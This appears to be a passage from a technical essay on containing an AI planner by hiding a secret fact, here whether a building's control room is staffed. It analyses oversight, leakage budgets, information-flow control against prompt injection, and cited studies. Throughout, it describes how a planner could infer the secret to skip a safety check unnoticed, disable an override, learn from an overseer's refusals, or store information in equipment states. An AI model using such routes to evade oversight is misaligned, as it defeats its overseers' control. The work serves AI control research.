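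A designer could try to limit calculations as well as observations. An overseer would check each calculation before the planner ran it and allow it only if the result would not help a good predictor guess S. This is much harder than limiting sensor data, which an engineer can do once by disconnecting a sensor. A planner can rewrite a forbidden calculation in endless ways, so the overseer has to judge what the result would reveal rather than how the program is written.

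To do that, the overseer must predict S at least as well as the planner does. But if it can already calculate S, no result will change its prediction, and it will approve everything. The planner can also learn from refusals. If the overseer blocks a search for the seed, the search would probably have worked.

An approved table of numbers that reveals nothing about S today may reveal S once the planner has more time to study the table or another result to combine with it. The overseer would therefore have to keep re-examining everything it had allowed.

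Useful work can also depend on the variable the designer wants to hide. If that variable is how staff make decisions, searching for a cooling plan they would accept partly means predicting their decisions. An overseer that blocked all such predictions would leave the planner unable to do much useful work.

### Whether to rely on secrets at all

These difficulties raise the question of whether a safety measure should depend on the planner's ignorance. The case for this starts with the control over a contained system's inputs described earlier. Babcock and colleagues recommend identifying which information researchers should keep from such a system. They also propose internal barriers to protect tripwires, which are monitors that shut a system down if it appears to be behaving dangerously. The barriers would stop the system from disabling its tripwires and from learning what they are. Secrecy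 is then an extra layer of protection, because the barriers would still stop the system from disabling a tripwire it had found out about.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, is more sceptical in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*. He considers a system trained to answer questions honestly. If predicting what a person would say is easier, the system might learn to do that instead. In principle, hiding information about people could make such predictions harder and honesty the simpler option.

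Christiano doubts that this would work. The things people make reveal how they think, so the environment would leak some of the information. Training the system to answer questions would leak more, because the expected answers show how people understand the world. More broadly, he worries about relying on "security through obscurity", since systems will become better at working out the same hidden facts. He would rather find methods that are safe even if the system understands people and its own training well. Still, he concedes that hiding information would defeat some of his arguments for why the problem is hard, and says he might return to it if other approaches failed.

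Christiano also borrows cryptography's distinction between a protocol, which is the method for scrambling messages, and a key, which is the secret value the method uses. Cryptographers normally assume that an attacker knows the protocol, and they rely only on keeping the key secret, since they can choose it at random and replace it if it leaks. Christiano sometimes hopes that including other machine learning systems in the training process will make it too complex for a system to exploit. He compares this to hiding a key, or to giving the defender more computing power, because the complexity can grow along with the system's abilities.

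In the cooling example, the existence of the control room's override is like a protocol. It stays the same for years, and manuals, error messages and staff all refer to it. A planner needs to discover it only once, and testing whether the planner knows it is hard because it never varies. Today's value of S is more like a key, because each morning's coin toss replaces it. But S has only two possible values, so the planner can guess it correctly half the time.

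The distinction matters for the safety check. The planner gains 1 unit if it skips the check unnoticed and loses 10 if staff notice. A designer could hide from the planner that anyone ever inspects its logs, but the secret would be gone for good once the planner found out. The designer could instead announce that staff will inspect the logs from 20% of days, chosen at random. Skipping the check would then have an expected value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, so the planner would do better to perform it every day, as long as it couldn't alter the logs.

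If staff make the random choice after the day has ended, nothing the planner observes during the day can depend on it. But its observations can depend on S, because the coin toss happens in the morning and the people who come in as a result warm the control room all day.

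## Removing the information and counting the cost to the task

The completed inventory lists the inputs that could depend on S. The designer can remove each dependence by changing the building, changing what the planner receives, or limiting what it remembers. All of these tend to make the planner worse at running the chillers, because it uses the same inputs for that task.

### Changing the building

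Masking the occupancy sensor changed only the observation function O, whereas giving the control room its own cooling system and electricity meter changes the transition function T. If the separation is complete, it hides occupancy from the planner under every policy, including untested ones. The designer has to pay for duplicate equipment, and the planner can no longer shift cooling between the control room and other rooms. The separation fails if the two systems still share something. For example, if both release heat through the same rooftop cooling tower, the extra load on staffed days slightly warms the water that returns to the planner's chillers.

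A cheaper option is to make empty days physically resemble staffed ones. The staff and their screens give off 500 W, so a controller outside the planner's reach could switch on a 500 W heater whenever the room is empty. Over 24 hours the heater would use 12 kWh, and removing its heat would take another 4 kWh, so each empty day would use an extra 16 kWh. The heater and the screens would both need to be on a meter whose readings the planner never receives, or the planner could tell the days apart by their electricity use. Other sensors might still reveal the difference, because staff also open doors and breathe out moisture, which a steady heater wouldn't reproduce.

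### Changing the readings

Instead of changing the building, the designer can give the planner readings from a simulation that assumes the control room is always empty. The simulation uses the weather and the planner's commands to calculate the resulting temperatures, equipment status, energy use and reward. If none of the simulation's other inputs depends on S, nothing the planner receives does either, whatever commands it sends. The planner might detect that the readings are simulated, but that wouldn't help it infer S.

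The simulation has to replace every input that depends on S. If the real electricity meter stayed connected, the planner could compare its readings with the simulated energy use and infer whether the room was staffed. Engineers often correct a simulation with real measurements to stop it from drifting, but each correction could reveal S again. Without corrections, the planner manages a building it can't observe. It would provide too little cooling on staffed days, and the control room could warm by 1.8 °C an hour until a separate thermostat took over.

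Adding an independent random error to each reading makes that reading less informative, but the planner can average the errors away over a day. The designer could instead draw one error each morning and add it to every reading that day. Suppose the control room is 0.5 °C warmer on staffed days and the daily error has a standard deviation of 2 °C. A planner using only the room's temperature level would guess S correctly about 55% of the time, however many readings it took. But a constant error doesn't hide changes in temperature, so the planner could turn the chillers down and measure how fast the room warms. Enough noise to hide the rate of warming would make the thermometer nearly useless for controlling the temperature.

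Coarsening gives different temperatures the same reading. If the control room is 0.2 °C warmer on staffed days and the thermometer rounds to the nearest degree, staffing changes the reading only about a fifth of the time. But the planner can influence when that happens by adjusting the chillers so that the room would be at 22.4 °C if empty and 22.6 °C if staffed, which round to 22 and 23. Rounding to the nearest 5 °C would leave fewer of these boundaries, but the planner could still look for one, and the readings would give little indication of whether the room was comfortable.

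Delaying the readings works if S changes before they arrive. Because a coin toss sets S each morning, the designer could hold back each day's readings until the next day. A delay of an hour would not help, since S stays the same all day. If a real staff rota set S instead, and staffing matched the previous day's 80% of the time, a planner that worked out yesterday's value would still have 0.28 bits of information about today's. The delay would also make the planner worse at its task, because it would not find out about a broken chiller until the following day.

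### Clearing the memory

The designer could clear the planner's memory after every step and then try to protect each observation separately. The planner could then no longer compare the two temperature readings that together reveal S. But clearing its memory can also make it worse at its task, as the two-state example in the first section showed. A cooling planner without memory couldn't keep track of how much heat the walls had stored.

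Clearing the planner's memory each morning would reduce task performance less. It would remove notes from earlier days, but the planner could still combine readings from the same day.

Even a planner whose memory is cleared at every step can store information in its surroundings. Suppose the building has two identical chillers, A and B, and needs only one at a time. The planner runs A if the first temperature reading is warm and B if it is cool. This choice doesn't affect the temperature, but the next observation includes which chiller is running as well as the second reading. The planner can infer the first reading from the running chiller and compare it with the second. The room is staffed exactly when the two readings differ, so this single observation is enough to tell whether it is staffed.

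A planner could leave such a mark without any tendency to seek out S. An energy-saving policy normally sets the chillers according to recent temperatures, so their settings already record those temperatures. Hiding the equipment status would not be enough, because a room that the planner has cooled stays cool for a while. A planner built on a language model could also leave marks in files, calendar entries or messages to other agents. Clearing a planner's memory therefore gives no general protection unless the planner also cannot observe any lasting effect of its earlier actions.

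### Tracking labels in language-model agents

In software agents, unlike in buildings, a program can record where each piece of data came from. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that does this by labeling data as public or secret, and as trusted or untrusted. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter label of the two. Before the agent uses a tool, such as one that sends email, an ordinary program, not the language model, checks the labels against a fixed policy to decide whether to allow the call.

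FIDES can also hide data from the model. If a tool returns something with a stricter label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores the content and shows the model only a name for it, such as "#read_emails_0". The model can pass this name to another tool, which receives the content itself. An agent could forward three emails this way without reading them. A cooling planner could pass an occupancy reading from the sensor to the vents using only its name.

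This works for tasks where the same sequence of steps is right whatever the hidden data contains. Costa and colleagues contrast these with tasks such as completing everything on a to-do list, where the agent has to know what is on the list before it can act. For such tasks, FIDES can query a second, isolated language model about the hidden data and restrict the answer to a fixed format. A policy may then allow a yes-or-no answer to influence important actions, because it carries at most 1 bit. That greatly limits what an attacker could achieve by hiding instructions in an email, but it would not protect S, which is itself only 1 bit.

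Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that includes attacks of that kind. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped all the attacks. When both systems had to obey the policies, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent using GPT-4o, and 16% more using the reasoning model o1. Hiding data can therefore make an agent more useful if the alternative is to block its actions. With the policy checks turned off, FIDES's extra mechanisms reduced performance by 6.3%.

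These results are about stopping attacks and don't show whether an agent could infer a hidden fact. The formal guarantee, explicit secrecy, covers only direct flows, in which a program copies secret data or calculates something from it and puts the result where an observer can read it. It does not cover what the observer can infer from which tools the agent uses, the order it uses them in, timing, or the length of network messages. If an agent orders lunch only when the control room is staffed, the lunch order reveals S even though it contains no occupancy data. Costa and colleagues considered noninterference, which would cover the order of tool calls, but judged it too restrictive because, after reading anything secret, the agent would essentially have to stop using any tool that might write to a public place.

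For the cooling planner, the larger gap is that labels follow data only through software, while information about S also spreads physically through the building. The occupancy sensor's output would carry a secret label, but readings from a thermometer in the warm control room would not, unless the designer had already identified the thermometer as a leak. Costa and colleagues also aim to protect data from outsiders, who cannot observe what the model receives, whereas the designer in the cooling example wants to keep S from the model itself.

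### Telling a model to ignore a fact

It would be much simpler to leave the occupancy reading in the planner's input and tell the planner not to use it. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) provides evidence on how well this might work. Games often give a language model a full description of a scene and have it speak as one character, who knows less. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. The model's character overhears them but doesn't understand Spanish, and a companion asks what they said.

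Zhang wrote 480 scenes and gave each a twin that was identical except for the hidden fact. The main measure was how often a reply mentioned its own scene's fact minus how often it mentioned the twin's, so that lucky guesses cancelled out. Across 11 open-weight models, this difference was 67 percentage points for speech in a language the character did not know and 72 for speech marked as inaudible.

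Most of the models understood the restriction. When Zhang asked directly whether the character could understand the foreign speech, ten of the 11 answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes. Even in scenes where models answered correctly, they used the hidden content at a rate of 68 points. Adding a sentence saying that the character didn't speak the language lowered the rate by 33 points, but it stayed between 39 and 69 for six models. In four of the models, changing the hidden fact also shifted characters' choices between two places to search by 49 to 63 points.

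Newer proprietary models did much better. Five of the six that Zhang tested stayed at or below 9 points in the main conditions, and three of those, including GPT-6 Sol, stayed at or below 1. The exception, Claude Sonnet 5.5, fell from 26 points to 3 on foreign speech when it used more reasoning. But good behaviour could depend on details of the input that seem irrelevant, so a designer who tested only one format could miss a failure. Rearranging the scene description raised the open-weight model Gemma-4-31B from 0 to 62 points, and changing four features of the input together raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21.

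Role-play differs from controlling a building, and most of these restrictions described what the character could perceive rather than telling the model to ignore something, so the result for a planner could be better or worse. But even if the planner obeyed perfectly, the history would still contain the full bit about S. The designer would have to trust the planner to follow the instruction, which is unwise if the reason for hiding S is that the planner might misbehave. When Zhang gave the models only what the character could observe, the leak stopped, and the characters could still report what they were allowed to know.

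### Training an agent to keep a secret

Another group of methods trains an agent to give up some reward in exchange for secrecy. Cundy and Ermon consider an agent that knows a sensitive fact Sₜ and must avoid revealing it through its actions. They train it to maximise

expected total reward − Σₜ λₜ I(Aₜ; Sₜ)

Here Aₜ is the action at step t, and λₜ sets the penalty for each unit of information that the action reveals.

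In one test, an assistant connects its owner to websites for ten steps. The owner has one of four internet addresses, which the assistant should keep secret. Each address has a matching server that gives a reward of 1 per step, while the other three give 0.5. The assistant can also spend one step buying a virtual private network (VPN), after which every server gives 0.9. Without a penalty, the assistant always chose the matching server, for a total reward of 10, and each action revealed 1.99 of the address's 2 bits. With the penalty, it bought the VPN first and then used the same server every time. It earned 8.1, and each action revealed less than 0.01 bits. Always using one server without a VPN would have kept the secret equally well but earned only 6.25 on average.

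Planning for secrecy can be better than adding noise. Cundy and Ermon also trained an agent with a differential-privacy method that adds random noise during learning. At the highest noise level, the agent earned a reward of 7.5 and still revealed 0.16 bits per action. It lost more reward and kept less secret than the agent that planned for secrecy, though differential privacy has a different purpose, so this result doesn't measure its general value. In the cooling example, the equivalent of the VPN would be an early investment that makes S irrelevant to later decisions, such as a separate cooling unit for the control room.

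Like masking each observation, a penalty on each step ignores what several actions reveal together. It also protects only the steps it covers. In a delivery task, Cundy and Ermon penalised only the first action, and the agent revealed a large amount of information with its next one. Karabag, Ornik and Topcu (2018), in *Least Inferable Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, note that an agent that minimises the information from each observed step may take more steps to finish, and so reveal more in total.

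Cundy and Ermon therefore offer a second penalty that covers the whole sequence of actions and non-sensitive states. In the delivery task, it lowered the estimated information about a two-valued secret only from about 0.65 to 0.50 bits. No policy could have reached zero, because the secret affects the customer's starting point, which the agent can't change. With the paper's settings, the starting point alone carries about 0.72 bits, so both estimates were probably too low. They came from a second model trained to predict the secret, and a penalty based on such a model can remove only the information it detects. In another task, the estimated information about the secret was zero when the model assumed a bell-shaped distribution, but a more flexible estimate increased in later steps.

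Shi, Bu and Fu (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Opacity-Enforcement in Markov Decision Processes*, instead maximise secrecy subject to a minimum reward. They measure secrecy as the uncertainty that remains for an observer who knows the agent's policy and has seen the whole sequence of sensor readings. In their test, a robot moves around a grid with four sensors, each of which detects it 90% of the time when it is in range. The robot has to earn a reward of at least 0.3 in ten steps.

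When the robot had to hide whether it ended in one of several secret squares, the observer was left with 0.93 bits of uncertainty out of a possible 1, and the robot earned 0.328. It did this by moving between the sensors' ranges in confusing ways. Policies that were simply more random left less than 0.4 bits. But when the robot had to hide which of four corners it had started from, only 0.33 of the original 2 bits remained, because the sensors usually revealed the starting corner and no later movement could undo that.

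In a follow-up, *Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes*, Shi, Udupa and colleagues (2025) used a different grid with five sensors that were less reliable. They report 0.89 bits of uncertainty about the robot's final square at a reward of 0.313. With three possible starting points, 1.01 bits of uncertainty about the start remained, out of a maximum of 1.58. This uncertainty was highest before training, when the robot moved at random, and fell as the robot learned to reach its goals.

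The follow-up also shows that memory can help an agent hide information from an observer. In a small example, the agent has two steps to move to one of two places, where a sensor has a 50% chance of detecting it at each step. An agent with memory can wait for one step and then move, giving the sensor only one chance to detect it. This leaves the observer with 0.5 bits of uncertainty about where the agent ended up. An agent without memory has to follow the same rule at both steps, so it can't reliably wait exactly once, and it can leave the observer with at most about 0.41 bits of uncertainty.

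In all of these studies, the acting agent keeps the secret and someone else tries to discover it. In containment, the designer wants to hide S from the acting agent, which is the planner. If knowing S would increase the planner's reward, the planner has a reason to choose actions that reveal S. A designer could penalise the planner during training for acquiring information about S, but the protection would last only as long as the planner's policy avoided that information. The exact condition has to hold for every policy, so the designer can't rely on the planner's cooperation to meet it.

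The methods might still be useful for parts of the system that the designer controls. For example, the controller of the balancing heater knows S and needs to hide it from the planner while using as little energy as possible. But the observers in these studies only watch, while the planner also sends commands, so the controller would have to hide S under every sequence of commands the planner might send.

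### What the planner loses by not knowing

Hiding S costs nothing if the same action is best on staffed and empty days. When the best action depends on S, a payoff table gives the cost. Suppose that on a hot day the planner can either cool the control room or let it warm, with these rewards:

| Action | Room staffed | Room empty |
|---|---|---|
| Cool the control room | 8 | 4 |
| Let it warm | 0 | 10 |

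If the planner has information about S, it cools the room on staffed days and lets it warm on empty ones. Both kinds of day are equally likely, so its average reward is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9. Without that information, cooling gives an average reward of 6 and letting the room warm gives 5, so the planner always cools. Hiding S therefore reduces the average reward by 3 units a day, or one third.

How much reward the planner loses without S depends on the prior. If the room is staffed on 95% of days, a planner that knows S averages a reward of 8.1 and one that always cools averages 7.8, so the loss is only 0.3. Partial information can also recover much of the loss. If staffed and empty days are equally likely, a sensor that is right 85% of the time gives the planner 0.39 bits about S and raises its average reward from 6 to 7.95, about two-thirds of the gain from knowing S.

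Letting another device make the decision that depends on S can avoid some of the loss. The planner could send the vents a rule, "cool if occupied, otherwise let the room warm", and a local controller with its own occupancy sensor could apply it. The building would then earn the full 9 units. But nothing that depends on the outcome could return to the planner that day, including the reward, because the planner could infer from a reward of 8 that the room was staffed and from a reward of 10 that it was empty. The planner therefore could not immediately check whether the rule was working, and a poor rule could stay in place for a long time.

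In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers made a more general point about keeping AI systems inside a sealed virtual world. He argued that a system must affect us in some way to be useful, and that even observing it lets information out. A similar argument applies to information going in. A designer could hide S perfectly by disconnecting every input that staffing might affect, but in a real building that could leave the planner with little more than a weather forecast for setting the chillers.

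## Setting a budget when some leakage remains

If disconnecting every input that staffing affects would make the planner useless, the designer has to accept that it will learn something about S. A budget limits how much the planner may learn over an episode, the period in which S keeps the same value. In the cooling example, an episode is one day, or 288 five-minute steps. The budget has to cover the whole episode, because hundreds of clues that each reveal almost nothing about S can together support a confident guess.

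### How weak clues add up

Suppose that at each step the planner receives a reading that matches S 55% of the time, with independent errors. One reading gives it 0.007 bits of information about S. It can guess S much more accurately by collecting readings and choosing the value that most of them indicate.

| Readings | Majority guess is right | Sum of single-reading information | Actual information |
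|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0.007 bits | 0.007 bits |
| 100 | 84% | 0.72 bits | 0.49 bits |
| 400 | 98% | 2.9 bits | 0.91 bits |

After 100 readings, the expected number of matches is 55, with a standard deviation of about 5, so the majority is wrong only if the count falls at least one standard deviation short. After 400 readings, the expected number is 220, with a standard deviation of about 10, so the count would have to fall at least two standard deviations short for the majority to be wrong.

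The sum overstates what the planner learns, and for 400 readings it exceeds the 1 bit that S contains. It is still a valid upper limit if the readings are independent given S, meaning that someone who already knew S could learn nothing about one reading from another. For two readings Y₁ and Y₂:

I(S; Y₁, Y₂) = H(Y₁, Y₂) − H(Y₁, Y₂ | S)
= H(Y₁, Y₂) − H(Y₁ | S) − H(Y₂ | S)
≤ H(Y₁) + H(Y₂) − H(Y₁ | S) − H(Y₂ | S)
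= I(S; Y₁) + I(S; Y₂)

The second line uses the independence given S. The third holds because the joint entropy of two readings never exceeds the sum of their separate entropies.

Without this independence, the sum can be far too high or far too low. In the control-room example described earlier, the designer adds one random error to the thermometer each morning. A single reading gives about 0.01 bits, so the sum for a day is more than 3 bits. But if the temperature is steady, the other 287 readings add nothing, because they all contain the same error.

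Now suppose the designer adds the same daily error to a thermometer in the corridor, where staffing has no effect. The corridor reading alone gives 0 bits, so the sum for the two thermometers is still 0.01 bits. But the planner can subtract one reading from the other, which cancels the error and leaves the temperature difference between the two places. If that difference is otherwise steady, the planner learns almost the full bit.

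### An information budget and a ratio budget

An information budget avoids this problem by limiting the sum of the conditional terms in the chain rule. Each term is the information that a new observation adds to the history. If no observation can add more than ε bits, whatever the history and the planner's action, then T steps add at most Tε bits, and a budget of B bits allows B/ε steps.

With a budget of 0.1 bits, at least 0.9 bits of uncertainty about S remain on average, so the planner can guess S correctly at most about 68% of the time. If each reading matches S 55% of the time, the budget lasts for 13 readings, or 65 minutes. The budget limits only the average leakage, so the planner could still become nearly certain of S on rare days.

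A ratio budget prevents that by limiting the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one value of S than under the other. It is easiest to follow in terms of odds, here the probability that the room is empty divided by the probability that it is staffed. Bayes' rule gives

odds after T steps = odds at the start × the product of T likelihood ratios

The policy's own probabilities are the same under both values of S, so they cancel in the likelihood ratio. If each step's likelihood ratio is at most r in either direction, T steps can multiply the odds by at most rᵀ. Differential privacy limits a similar ratio, which compares two databases that differ in one person's record. Its limit is e^ε, so multiplying the limits means adding the values of ε.

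The designer can set the limit using the payoffs from the safety check described earlier. The planner gains 1 unit if it skips the check unnoticed and loses 10 if it is caught, so skipping is worthwhile only if the odds that the room is empty exceed 10. The odds start at 1, so the designer can require the product of the readings' likelihood ratios to stay below 10. A reading that matches S 55% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 0.55/0.45 = 1.22. Eleven such readings can raise the odds to at most 9.1, and a twelfth could raise them to 11.1.

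| Each reading matches S | Information budget of 0.1 bits | Ratio budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 3 readings (15 minutes) | 5 readings (25 minutes) |
| 55% of the time | 13 readings (65 minutes) | 11 readings (55 minutes) |
| 51% of the time | 346 readings (more than a day) | 57 readings (4 hours 45 minutes) |

Reducing the match rate from 55% to 51% makes the information budget last about 25 times as long, but the ratio budget only about five times. The information in a weak clue shrinks with the square of the gap between its match rate and 50%, because most of the correct and incorrect readings cancel out. The ratio budget has to allow for days when every reading points the same way, even though this happens on only about one day in 650 with 11 readings at 55%.

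The ratio budget is strict, but it limits how much the planner's behaviour can depend on S. With a budget of 10, any behaviour can be at most ten times as likely on empty days as on staffed ones, because the limit still holds when we add up the probabilities of all the histories that lead to that behaviour. If the planner skips the check on 0.1% of staffed days, it skips it on at most 1% of empty days. An information budget doesn't guarantee this kind of limit for rare behaviour.

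Once a budget runs out, the planner can't receive anything that depends on S until the next morning's coin toss. Few buildings could switch off their thermometers after an hour, so it is more useful to start with a full day and calculate how much each reading can reveal. For the ratio budget to last all day, each reading could match S at most about 50.2% of the time. A single command that reveals S would use up either budget at once, so the designer has to calculate the limits for the most revealing action available.

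A fixed S can leak at most 1 bit, but a record of when people come and go can keep growing. Mestel proves that in deterministic systems with finitely many states, the largest possible leak grows either linearly or logarithmically with the length of the run. An efficient algorithm can determine which growth rate applies to a given system.

For example, a door log that shows only when the first person ever arrived can give at most 8.2 bits in a day and 16.7 in a year. A log that shows at every step whether anyone is inside can give up to 288 bits in a day and 105,120 in a year. Mestel regards logarithmic growth, as in the first log, as safe and linear growth, as in the second, as dangerous. But even 8.2 bits would be far too many if one of them were S. The theorem also doesn't cover noisy systems such as a real building.

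### Directed information

A record of comings and goings raises another problem, because people react to what the building does. Ordinary leakage calculations start from a table of the probability of each observation given each secret value. They treat this table as a description of the system alone, but with feedback it also describes how people behave.

Alvim's thesis, *Formal Approaches to Information Hiding* (2011), illustrates this with an online shop. The shop offers a cheap or an expensive product with equal probability, and either a poor or a rich customer, whose identity is secret, then buys it. Suppose the poor customer buys two-thirds of the cheap products and one-third of the expensive ones. Given that the buyer was poor, the chance that the product was cheap is two-thirds. If the poor customer's share of expensive purchases falls to one-sixth, that chance rises to four-fifths,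 even though the shop hasn't changed. A maximum leak calculated from the original probabilities would therefore be wrong.

Mutual information has a related weakness, because it measures how strongly two sequences are associated without regard to which influences the other. Directed information separates the two directions. Let Sₜ be whether the room is staffed in hour t, and Oₜ what the planner observes then. The directed information from staffing to observations over T hours is

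I(S₁…S_T → O₁…O_T) = Σₜ I(S₁…Sₜ; Oₜ | O₁…Oₜ₋₁)

Each term includes staffing only up to hour t. The corresponding formula for mutual information includes the whole sequence S₁…S_T in every term, so it also counts the effect of observations on later staffing. Alvim notes that the directed information from staffing to observations and the directed information in the other direction add up to the mutual information. The rest of the mutual information, after subtracting the part from staffing to observations, is therefore the dependence of each hour's staffing on earlier observations.

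One of Alvim's examples can be adapted to the cooling planner. Suppose the planner can see a lamp in the building that turns red or green at random each hour. Staff come in for the next hour if it is green and stay away if it is red. Over 24 hours, the mutual information between the lamp and the staffing is 23 bits, because each colour except the last determines the following hour's staffing. The directed information from staffing to the lamp is zero, because staffing never affects the lamp.

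Alvim argues that only the directed information is leakage, because how people react is background knowledge that the observer already has. This is the right measure for deciding what to repair, since changing the building's sensors can't reduce a leak they don't cause. But in 23 of the 24 hours, the planner can still determine whether the room is staffed. A designer who wants to prevent this has to budget for the mutual information as well, or stop staff from reacting to things the planner can see or control.

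If S stays fixed all day, it receives no feedback, so the directed information equals the mutual information, and the chain-rule sum in the information budget measures both. It still matters which time steps the terms include. Alvim points out that an earlier measure by Gray includes secret values only up to the previous step, so it gives zero for any system that runs for a single step, even one that reveals its secret immediately.

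### What an adaptive planner gains

The planner also introduces feedback, because it can choose each action after seeing the result of the last one. Boreale and Pampaloni (2015), in *Quantitative Information Flow Under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries*, show how much this can help. In their example, one of N envelopes, chosen at random, contains a secret bit, and every other envelope contains the number of the right one. An adaptive searcher can follow the hint and needs to open at most two envelopes, while a searcher who has to fix the order in advance may have to open nearly all of them.

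With 100 envelopes, opening two in a fixed order gives 0.02 bits about the secret on average, while opening two adaptively gives the full bit. A designer who tested only fixed sequences of commands would set the budget far too high.

In some systems, the advantage of adapting has a limit. Boreale and Pampaloni prove that for any adaptive strategy of length l that uses k different actions, some fixed sequence of k × l actions reveals at least as much. The fixed sequence performs each action l times, so its results include every result the adaptive strategy could have used. If repeating an action always gives the same answer, the fixed sequence needs only k actions.

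In one example, an attacker wants to find one patient among ten in a hospital table, which takes 3.32 bits. The attacker can ask for the patient's postcode, age or discharge date. One adaptive strategy that asks two questions gives 2.45 bits, while asking all three in a fixed order gives 2.92.

For a planner with ten commands and 20 steps, testers would need a fixed sequence of 200 commands to match every adaptive strategy. But the proof assumes that the system has no memory, meaning each answer depends only on the secret and the current action. A building stays cool after the planner has cooled it, so the effect of one command depends on earlier ones. The theorem therefore can't replace a limit that holds at every history.

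Boreale and Pampaloni also show that fixed strategies can reveal as much as adaptive ones when there is no limit on the number of actions. If the results of even one repeatable action have slightly different probabilities on staffed and empty days, repeating it enough times will reveal S almost completely. Limiting the planner to simpler strategies would only delay this.

### What a bounded leak buys

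Some proposals for containing AI systems assume that a planner with little information can't do much, however intelligent it is. They rely on a result by Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, about how far a controller can reduce a system's entropy, that is, make its state more predictable. Open-loop control acts without observing the system, like a heater on a timer. Closed-loop control uses observations, like a thermostat. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) gives the result for a single closed-loop action:

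ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

X is the system's state, C is the controller, and each ΔH is a reduction in entropy. For each bit the controller gathers about the system, it can therefore reduce the system's entropy by at most one bit more than open-loop control could.

Suppose a room is warm or cool with equal probability, and the only available action turns a warm room cool and a cool room warm. Without a thermometer, the planner can't make the temperature any more predictable. With a perfect thermometer, it can cool a warm room and leave a cool one alone, which removes the whole bit of uncertainty. A thermometer that is right 85% of the time provides 0.39 bits of information. If the planner acts only when the reading is warm, the room ends up cool 85% of the time, which reduces the entropy by the same 0.39 bits.

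The open-loop term already makes the result less useful for containment. If the planner also had a command that made the room cool regardless of its starting temperature, it wouldn't need a thermometer. A planner that could disable the override from every location wouldn't need information about whether anyone was in the control room.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, found a counterexample to a broader conjecture, that observing N more bits lets a system steer the world by at most N more bits. He measured steering by how much the outcome reveals about the system's goal. In his counterexample, a channel can carry a million-bit message, but only if the sender includes the correct 50-bit password. A sender who has to guess the password succeeds with probability 2⁻⁵⁰ and gets about a billionth of a bit through on average, so learning those 50 bits lets the sender transmit about a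 million more.

The counterexample is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd's inequality. Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, defines the open-loop term as the largest reduction possible from any starting distribution, not just the actual one. In one of those distributions, the password is certain to match the one the sender uses. If the message overwrites a million random bits of storage, the open-loop term is therefore at least a million bits. The inequality then holds easily, but it gives no useful bound for a planner that doesn't yet have the password.

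A multiplicative limit suits the password better than an additive one. Mestel restates the "miracle" theorem, which applies to any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1. If a system's maximal leakage is n bits, observing its output can multiply the best expected payoff by at most 2ⁿ. Fifty bits of leakage can therefore raise a success rate from 2⁻⁵⁰ to 1.

S has 1 bit, so knowing it can at most double the payoff. In the hot-day example, knowing S raised the planner's average reward from 6 to 9, a factor of 1.5. But a small gain can come with a large change in behaviour. If staffed and empty days are equally likely and the payoffs for the safety check are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, knowing S increases the expected payoff by only 5%. Yet the planner goes from never skipping the check to skipping it on half of all days.

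Those who favour limiting information reply that a password is useful only to a system that has, or can get, much more information. A bank password is useless to someone who doesn't know which bank it belongs to or how to make a transfer. They argue that if the designer also limits the planner's prior knowledge and everything the password unlocks, the planner still won't have enough information to act effectively.

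The reply is right that the million-bit message has to come from somewhere, and in Wentworth's example the sender already has it. But a planner built on a language model already knows a great deal from its training. The password may be the only information it lacks, and a budget for new observations can't remove what it learned in training.

A budget has to account for information that could help the planner learn S later, even if that information is unrelated to S. Suppose the control room has a camera that shows S, and the planner can view its pictures by entering a four-digit code. The code contains 13.3 bits and is unrelated to S, so a budget that counted only information about S would allow a maintenance note to reveal the code. At the next step, the planner could enter the code and learn the full bit of S. The designer therefore has to apply the per-step limit to histories in which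 the planner already has the code, even if it currently has only a one in 10,000 chance of guessing it.

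## Checking a limit by calculation

A limit has to hold for every history the planner could reach, but recordings can cover only a few of them. If the designer has a mathematical model of the environment, a calculation can sometimes cover them all. How hard the calculation is depends on the model and the guarantee. Exact removal can be easier to check than opacity, even though it is the stronger guarantee.

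### Position, velocity and gravity

The simplest models are linear, meaning that the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the action. The cart described earlier is an example. Its state consists of a position p and a velocity v, and with readings 0.1 s apart it changes by

p′ = p + 0.1v
v′ = v

These weights form a matrix A with rows (1, 0.1) and (0, 1). A row of weights, C, represents the sensor. A position sensor has C = (1, 0) and a speedometer has C = (0, 1). The first reading is C times the starting state, the second is CA times the starting state, and so on. Stacking these rows gives the observability matrix. It needs only as many rows as the state has variables, because every later row is a weighted sum of those. Its rank is the number of rows that add information not already in the rows above them.

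| Sensor | First row, C | Second row, CA | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | (1, 0) | (1, 0.1) | 2 |
| Velocity | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |

The position sensor gives the planner two independent equations for two unknowns, so it can solve for the velocity. With the speedometer, the second equation repeats the first. Moving the cart's starting point by 5 m would not change any speedometer reading, so the planner cannot work out the absolute position, however many readings it gets.

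To hide one fact, a designer doesn't need to hide the whole state. Suppose S shifts the starting state by a fixed amount d and changes nothing else. The exact condition holds if the observability matrix times d is zero. For example, if S determines which of two depots the cart left from, then d is a change in position alone, and a planner with only a speedometer can't learn S.

This calculation covers every policy, because in a linear system an action adds a known amount to later readings, which the planner can subtract. No choice of actions therefore reveals more than any other. A linear model can't represent the command to request permission from the control room, because that command's effect depends on S in a way that isn't additive.

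The control room's temperature does fit. With the chillers off, 500 W of extra heat warms the room by 0.15 °C every five minutes. If the state consists of the temperature and S, the matrix has rows (1, 0.15) and (0, 1). This is the cart's matrix with S in place of velocity, so temperature readings give rank 2 and reveal S.

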